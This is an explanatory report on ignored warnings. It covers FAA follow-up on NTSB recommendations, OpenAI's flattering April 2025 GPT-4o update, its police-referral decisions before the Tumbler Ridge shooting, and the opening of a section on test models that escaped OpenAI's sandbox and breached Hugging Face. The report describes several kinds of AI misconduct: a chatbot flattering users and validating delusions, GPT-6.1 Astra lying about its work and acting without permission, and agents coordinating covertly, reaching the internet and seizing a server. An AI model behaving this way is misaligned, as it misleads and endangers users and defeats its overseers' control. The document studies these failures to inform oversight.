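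No agency could investigate every report the ASRS receives. But NASA issued only about 156 alerts a year between 2014 and 2023, and requiring a written answer to each would take fairly little work. Lawmakers writing incident-reporting rules for AI companies must also decide whether to require a response.

### What the Board recommended

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Several deal with how warnings are shared and used:

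- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them.
- It should promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision or a collision-avoidance alarm.
- The Department of Transportation's inspector general should audit data sharing at all air traffic control facilities, and the FAA should then make sure that outside parties, such as helicopter operators, are included.
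- The department should convene an independent panel to review the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic branch.

These would make it much harder to overlook a pattern of encounters. But none of the 50 would require the FAA to answer controllers who propose a change.

The NTSB's recommendations get more follow-up than the controllers' did because the Board grades the replies. In September 2026 it rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. Homendy said this equipment could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The count does not show how much progress the FAA has made on the database or the notifications, and the Board can rate a reply acceptable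 when the work is only planned.

The NTSB cannot force the FAA to comply, so it has also turned to Congress. In July it urged lawmakers to reconcile competing House and Senate bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). In November the National Academies, which advise the government on science, warned of continued safety risks at the airport and called for stronger oversight (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

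## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some of its testers had thought beforehand that the new version felt wrong. They got an answer before the launch, unlike Washington's air traffic controllers, who had waited years for a response to their warnings. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against data showing that users liked the update, and decided to release it.

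The main sources are OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymously.

### What sycophancy is

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users or praises them instead of telling them the truth. A Stanford paper quoted in Fortune (2025) calls this a form of misalignment in which models "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement". Sycophancy can be harmless, as when a chatbot calls a dull idea brilliant, but according to OpenAI, the April update also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

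The flattery comes largely from training. Developers reward a model for answers that people prefer, and people often like to hear that they are right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a model may learn to exploit its raters' quirks instead of giving better answers. The workers in Prendergast's theory of yes men have a similar incentive, since their pay depends on agreeing with the manager.

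The risk was known before 2025. A researcher had described it in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. As Fortune pointed out during the rollback, OpenAI had also ruled out flattery in its Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave.

### From candidate to rollback

The update was for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions. A version that employees called HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told the Times.

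HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk with a model at length and judge whether its answers feel right. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

Accounts differ on how clearly the team warned of this. Three employees said Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, the warning no longer mentioned sycophancy, its most useful detail, when OpenAI made its decision.

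OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users quickly complained. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

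The rollback did not fix the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG was also better at math, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, so hundreds of millions of people kept using a version the company knew was too flattering.

### How the thumbs-up reward changed the model

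In the last stage of training, GPT-4o wrote answers, OpenAI's systems scored them, and the model became more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored highly. Each score combined several reward signals, such as whether the answer was correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

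A small example shows how this can happen. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If w is the share of the total score that depends on thumbs, the scores are:

- honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

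Training favors the honest answer as long as w, the weight of user approval, is below one third. Suppose that w starts at zero and each of three changes to the training adds 12 percentage points. Any two changes bring it to 24%, which still favors honesty, but all three bring it to 36%, which favors flattery. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that its changes to incorporate user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone, but may have caused the problem in combination.

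The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the new signal was too easy to satisfy. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), he argues that when a model is trained on several rewards, training will improve whichever is simplest. He also wonders who clicks the thumbs-up button. People click thumbs-down when they are frustrated, usually because something went wrong, but they may click thumbs-up only because they enjoyed the praise.

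OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had learned from millions of comparisons a day in which users chose between two responses. In passages quoted by ziyunli, a blogger, they write that early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users loved GPT-4o, so engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This is the same feedback loop as before, except that the approval came from users instead of a manager.

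### Why the testers lost the argument

OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh its testers' judgment against usage figures. It also had no launch test for sycophancy, so nobody could express the testers' unease as a number to compare with the other figures. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. Researchers were studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

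Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. In early 2023, when his team began tracking how often people used the product, some researchers asked why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. The company's spokesperson told the Times that it looks at this rate because people come back to a useful product.

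The launch decision is easier to understand from OpenAI's position. Lambert estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all the ones OpenAI could measure looked good. He adds that new models often feel strange to testers, so a company that held back every model that felt strange would release very little.

But the A/B test was poor evidence that the testers were wrong, because a flattering model would probably do well in it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one update in 20 is seriously sycophantic, and that 90% of sycophantic updates and 70% of the others win an A/B test. A win then raises the probability of sycophancy only slightly, from 5% to 6.3%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates but only 10% of the others, their unease raises the probability further, to 29%. On these numbers, the update would still probably be fine,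 but a 29% risk would easily justify waiting a few days to check. OpenAI was already working on a sycophancy test and could have hurried to finish it before the launch instead of afterwards.

The A/B test had a further weakness. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users' clicks were a misleading guide to a good answer, they would mislead both the training and the test. Model Behavior was useful because its members judged the answers differently.

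### Signs of distress that investigators did not search for

Another warning was lost after release, in a different part of the company. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to several senior colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the new behavior "on our radar".

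The company could not see how common such conversations were. Its investigations team was looking for problems like fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material, but not for signs of suicidal thoughts or psychological distress. An investigator could therefore have done the job perfectly without ever opening one of the conversations behind those emails.

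OpenAI employees had warned of the underlying danger years earlier. In 2020, many users of Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, became attached to their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, but in 2025 nobody was routinely checking ChatGPT conversations for these dangers. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm had been foreseen.

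After August 2025, OpenAI's safety team analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. It found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million people if the same user count applies. The two groups may overlap. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since some would have been ill anyway. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

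The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI also faced five lawsuits alleging wrongful death.

Such small percentages are easy to miss without a deliberate search. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain, on average, fewer than one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and half of such samples would contain none. Even if an A/B test included thousands of these people, its average satisfaction score would hide them.

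### The study with MIT

OpenAI did study its heaviest users. Its safety researchers became concerned in 2024 about a new voice mode after outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you". They worked with the MIT Media Lab on two projects, which they published in March 2025, the same month as the strange emails.

For the first project, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) collected 4,076 survey responses and ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. The classifiers looked for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support, without anyone reading the conversations. Most heavy users of the voice mode rarely or never triggered the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues warned that any harm would probably affect a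 small group and might not show up in platform-wide averages.

The other project was a randomized trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it.

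Voice mattered less than the researchers had expected. At average levels of use, people who used either voice reported slightly less loneliness and dependence than people who used text, but this advantage shrank or vanished with heavier use.

One idea from the study was to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees said some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The idea made no progress until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. ChatGPT now encourages people to take breaks.

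The criticism was reasonable. The trial randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but not the amount of time people spent, so it could not show that heavy use caused the harm. Lonely people may use chatbots more. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61% did not complete the study. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, participants reported their own feelings, and nobody tested whether breaks would help. The correlation between time spent and the change in socializing was −0.217, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation. The heaviest tenth of users was about 98 people, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, far less than the very long sessions that worried the researchers.

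These are good reasons not to claim that ChatGPT makes people lonely, but adding a reminder to take a break requires much less evidence. The reminder might help people who were becoming ill if the study was right, and would only give some users an unnecessary message to dismiss if it was wrong. The company could also have A/B tested the reminder, which would have produced the stronger evidence that the critics wanted. The researchers' hesitation probably also made the proposal easier to leave on a list, since nobody was pushing for it.

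### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its May 2 postmortem, it called the launch "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measurements. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and A/B tests looked good.

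That last commitment matters most for problems that, like sycophancy in April, have no test yet. But OpenAI did not specify how strong a qualitative signal had to be to block a launch, or who could make that decision. Testers who felt uneasy about the next update would still have to persuade people who had seen good metrics.

Lambert doesn't believe that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. He says the people who train models' behavior at the leading companies have more immediate problems to solve and are not thinking about how to retain users. He may be right about them, but the Times's account suggests that retention mattered to the people choosing between finished versions, who could have chosen the flattering one without anyone wanting it to flatter users.

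### Whether OpenAI has kept the promise

GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold, and in October Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by year's end. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took the wish for warmth into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and let users choose how friendly the chatbot should be. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. None of this breaks the promise, but it may have taught employees that a safer model could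 still count as a failure if people used it less.

The best evidence that OpenAI has changed is from September 2026, when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in canceling the model, OpenAI gave up an expected major improvement in how well it worked without human help.

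In 2025, deception tests mostly tracked progress, but this kind of bad behavior has now stopped a launch. OpenAI has also described a process for GPT-6 Astra that lets alignment tests block a model even before employees use it. These changes fulfill an important part of the promise.

OpenAI has not shown that it would block a launch on testers' impressions alone when the metrics look good. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. The people who wanted to stop that launch could therefore cite test results, whereas Model Behavior had only an impression in April 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have described any such case since, but this is only weak evidence that none occurred, because a company has little reason to announce that it delayed a minor update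 after a few testers disliked it.

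## OpenAI's police referrals before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager, for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. The warning had reached people who could have acted on it, although OpenAI's investigators were not looking for signs of psychological distress in 2025.

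OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged and banned the account and decided not to call the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees disagreed about that decision. Victims, their families and the provincial government allege much more in lawsuits, but no court has tested those claims yet.

### From the flag to the shooting

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarizes the Journal's account of what followed. About a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but management decided not to. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, summarizes the same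 report slightly differently, writing that the employees debated the matter and themselves decided against calling the police. This difference is central to the lawsuits, because the plaintiffs argue that managers overruled the staff.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the shooter's account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the case warranted a referral to the police. The company banned the account for a violation but did not refer the case to the police.

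The ban did not stop Van Rootselaar, who opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. The ban may have made the danger harder to see, because anyone who reviewed the new account would not have known about the old one.

Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed, and had later advised her on improving it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If these exchanges took place on the second account, OpenAI missed a more concrete warning than the one its staff had debated.

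On February 10, about eight months after the flag, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students and injured about two dozen others.

### What an imminence test leaves out

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company went to the police only when it saw a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm" to other people. OpenAI had publicly described a similar rule in 2025. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, that rule let a human reviewer report anyone they judged to be an imminent threat to others.

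The rule requires a threat to be both credible (the person seems to mean it and might be able to carry it out) and imminent (it is likely to happen soon). Someone who is seriously considering an attack but has not chosen a day may meet only the first condition.

O'Leary wrote that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". This sounds stricter than a test of risk, because a person can be dangerous without discussing a plan. She also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Reviewers had presumably given those details a lot of weight under the old criteria. But a user who gives all three is probably close to acting, and many people at an early stage could not give them all.

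By this test, the decision in June may well have been correct. The attack was eight months away, and nothing published so far shows that Van Rootselaar had picked a date. The rule was designed for emergencies and gave reviewers little guidance about serious threats with no date. The published accounts mention no step between banning a user and calling the police.

Timing also affects the decision rule described earlier in two opposing ways. A distant attack is less certain than one planned for tomorrow, because people change their minds. But police, doctors and relatives have more time to prevent it, so an early warning can be worth more than a late one. An imminence test accounts for the lower certainty but not for the extra time.

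A referral can also let police combine evidence that looks weak separately. The Decoder reported that Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. OpenAI's reviewers could see only what she had typed into ChatGPT. Police could have looked for other signs, such as access to guns or earlier complaints. It is unknown whether they would have done so or found enough to act on.

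### The reported meeting about referrals

The Journal also reported a wider disagreement within OpenAI about how often to call the police. OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, Inshorts' short summary of the Journal's report. At a meeting, some staff pushed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy.

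By O'Leary's description, hundreds of millions of people use the product. Even if that meant only 200 million, OpenAI's fifteen to thirty referrals a year amounted to fewer than one user in six million. This low rate suggests that reviewers were used to deciding against referral. It does not show that the threshold was too high, because nobody outside the company knows how many users posed a real danger.

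This could be an example of the feedback loop if investigators stopped recommending cases like the ones managers had turned down. If a company then bases its criteria on its past decisions, its judgment about a few cases becomes a rule for all later ones.

The reported facts fit a simpler explanation better, though. The staff at the meeting openly asked for more referrals rather than falling silent. They and the lawyers seem to have understood each other but disagreed about where to set the threshold for referrals. During Columbia's last flight, by contrast, engineers dropped their requests after misunderstanding what managers had refused.

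Showing that feedback changed later judgments would require comparing the number and strength of the referrals investigators recommended before and after managers turned some down. OpenAI has not published these figures. Inshorts gives no date for the meeting, so it is also unclear whether the decision about Van Rootselaar influenced the discussion or the other way around.

The evidence of one-sided feedback is better. Because the shooting made international news and police named the killer, OpenAI learned that it had missed a real danger. If another user whom reviewers decided not to report had assaulted a relative without making the news, OpenAI would probably never have known.

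### What the plaintiffs allege and OpenAI denies

Seven victims' families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Thirty people who were at the school during the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. Bond (2026) reported both sides' versions for NPR in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. British Columbia and the local school board sued on September 21, and by November there were 41 lawsuits.

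| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| What did the review find? | Investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police | The company did not identify credible and imminent planning |
| Who decided? | The global affairs team under Chris Lehane, with Altman's approval | Lehane was not involved, and investigators do not report to him |
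| Why? | To protect the company's image | Political and public relations factors played no part |
| Did OpenAI have a legal duty to warn? | Yes | No |

The global affairs team handles public relations, public policy and political relationships. If it did overrule the investigators, people whose job was to protect OpenAI's reputation made the final decision about a threat to human life. But the plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but lack firsthand knowledge. In the complaint that Bond quotes, they allege that the decision came from either Lehane or somebody in his chain of command.

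OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigations team and the legal department both report to him. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI treated deaths as acceptable in order to protect its brand, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Kwon replied that it was "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions did not prioritize safety.

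In the parts of his statement that NPR published, Kwon disputes who made the decision and why, but does not address whether investigators recommended a referral. By his account, the people who look for dangerous users and the lawyers who argue for privacy both report to him, which is a problem whatever Lehane's role was. The arrangement is a reasonable way to settle disagreements, but it does not give investigators an independent channel. An investigator who lost the argument would have had to go to someone above Kwon or outside the company.

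Several of the sources also overlap. British Columbia alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, but Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. The province's complaint therefore adds little evidence to the Journal's report. McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' more specific claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The two employees could confirm or deny this under oath if the cases go ahead.

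In a separate lawsuit, an anonymous woman, Jane Doe, alleged in April 2026 that OpenAI had deactivated her ex-boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it. She says the account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. She also says she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report extremely serious but took no further action. He was later arrested and charged over bomb threats and an assault, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

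OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts. If Doe's account is right, the automated system raised a valid alarm, and the human reviewers, whose job was to remove false ones, dismissed it. Doe's law firm, Edelson, also represents the Tumbler Ridge families, so the two sets of allegations are not entirely independent.

### The cases in court

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away from mediation and blamed the company for the September lawsuits, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). In its own suit, the province argues that a single phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack. The province wants damages to help pay for the town's recovery and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

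The two sides first argued about where to hold the trial. OpenAI said the cases belonged in British Columbia because they involved the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools, and because many witnesses were there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little compensation.

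In November OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss all 41 suits. They argue that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot, as it does books and video games, and that they had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He says ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers reply that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

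Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that this duty has never been applied to an AI company. The comparison has some merit, because in both cases someone confides in a listener who may be the only one to know. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to assess them, while an OpenAI reviewer sees a stranger's messages.

In the latest ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be released on December 8, except for those about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had opposed the release, citing Canadian privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US law against disclosing users' communications. Corley found that the company had not shown that the US law applied to ChatGPT. She also noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. The province opposed secrecy and had earlier asked OpenAI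 for the records without success.

The conversations should let outsiders judge whether what Van Rootselaar wrote in June 2025 met the rule in force at the time. Evidence of what the reviewers told their managers, if it exists, is in OpenAI's internal messages rather than in the conversations.

### The case for privacy

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues against a lower threshold. He accepts that in hindsight a report would have been better than a ban, but he thinks people should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sensible process and followed it. He warns that if the standard for reporting is too low, users could face police investigations "or worse" over something they wrote in private. And since technology companies handle nearly everything people write, the same standard would presumably spread to emails, text messages and stored documents.

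Low base rates make this worry much more serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 million people use ChatGPT and 50 of them are preparing a serious attack. Suppose also that reviewers refer 40 of those 50 to the police, and mistakenly refer one in 100,000 of everyone else. The police would receive 40 real warnings and about 5,000 false ones, or 125 innocent people for each dangerous one.

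Those people would often have had good reasons for what they typed. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that people bring up violence with ChatGPT in fiction, in history and politics, and out of fear or anger. Some are frightened by their own thoughts and looking for help. A visit from armed officers could be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis. If users come to expect such visits, some who most need help may stop confiding in anyone, and the company would see fewer signs of danger.

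A recent case in Brazil shows how much a referral can harm the person reported. OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, a misreading put an innocent man in custody. OpenAI could not control the outcome once it had shared the information.

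These are strong reasons to keep the threshold for police referrals well above the threshold for human review, but they apply less strongly to Van Rootselaar's account. Part of Geist's concern is that companies will read more private writing, and OpenAI's staff had already read hers by the time of the debate. The remaining question was whether to share it with the police, and some of the staff who had read it thought it was alarming enough to share.

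Some possible responses are also less drastic than a referral and don't involve the police. In July 2026 OpenAI began notifying parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Corley wrote that Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems. Such a notice might therefore have alerted her family to the ban in 2025, but only if they had linked their accounts to hers. OpenAI could also have kept her case open and looked harder for a second account.

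Geist would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and to report each year how many users they refer. Eby wants the government to go further and set a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. The proposals are compatible, since companies' published standards would show whether a national one was needed. A legal threshold would also make it harder for managers to quietly change the standard from one case to the next, though companies afraid of penalties might then refer too many people.

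### How OpenAI changed the rule

In her letter, sent 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary described a looser standard for police referrals. A conversation no longer had to include a target, a means and a time for OpenAI to treat the risk as imminent, and mental health and behavioral experts now helped with difficult cases. Under these criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

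O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least part of the revision came before the shooting. Global News asked the company when it had made the changes and got no answer. The date matters because, if the new criteria were in force by January 2026, reviewers would only have needed to apply them to the old cases in OpenAI's files to find that Van Rootselaar should be reported.

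In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked Altman to have OpenAI reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). This review resembles the checks below the threshold described earlier, and it would correct some of the one-sided feedback. Solomon said that OpenAI would do it, but according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

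Altman also agreed to give Solomon a report on OpenAI's new systems for identifying high-risk offenders, and Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model, CKOM reported. In a public letter to the town in April, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

In OpenAI's description of its process from that month, automated tools flag an account, and trained reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate. Escalated cases get a deeper investigation, which uses "structured criteria" to assess the risk, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. The wording of the rule has therefore barely changed since 2025, but the amount of evidence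 of a plan that reviewers need before they call a risk imminent has changed. OpenAI has not published the structured criteria that would show how much they need.

### Referrals since the shooting

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That rate comes to at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the 15 to 30 that the Journal reported. The two figures may not count exactly the same things, and ChatGPT may have gained users in between. But user growth alone is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, so OpenAI has almost certainly lowered its threshold for referrals.

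After a public disaster, lawsuits and threats of regulation, OpenAI refers far more people to the police than it used to. This is clearer evidence that reactions change later warnings than anything reported about 2025. The pressure is now to report. A reviewer who fails to report the next killer could appear in a court filing, while one who reports a harmless user will probably never hear about it. The old threshold for referral may have been too high, and the new one could become too low for similar reasons.

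OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news reports as support, one on the Brazilian farmer and the other on a cyberstalking case in Florida. As Rijo points out, the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how many there had been in earlier quarters. Two examples out of more than 200 referrals cannot show whether most were justified.

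OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and a new edition every six months. It has committed to include "relevant data" but has not said which figures. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, doubts that voluntary measures are enough, because the only people examining these safety systems also profit from the product. Publishing only the number of referrals would not address his concern. A more useful report would also give the number of cases in which investigators recommended calling the police and managers refused, and what later happened to those users, where that can be determined.

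## The warnings before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of the isolated environment OpenAI had built for them. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behavior more than six weeks earlier. They did not understand some of the signs, and top executives turned down a separate warning about how the company monitored its tests. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. OpenAI had advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate key findings, but the account of what staff knew is OpenAI's own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered what the models did in July but not the earlier incidents in training.

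| Date | Sign | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | A model left a note for other models on a shared server | Apparently nobody | None |
| Around May 26 | Models exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | None that OpenAI has described |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call staff | They let the test continue |
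| July 4–5 | The server failed, and models turned out to have taken it over | Incident responders | They rebuilt the server, and tests restarted on July 7 |
| July 8 | Models reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Apparently nobody | None |
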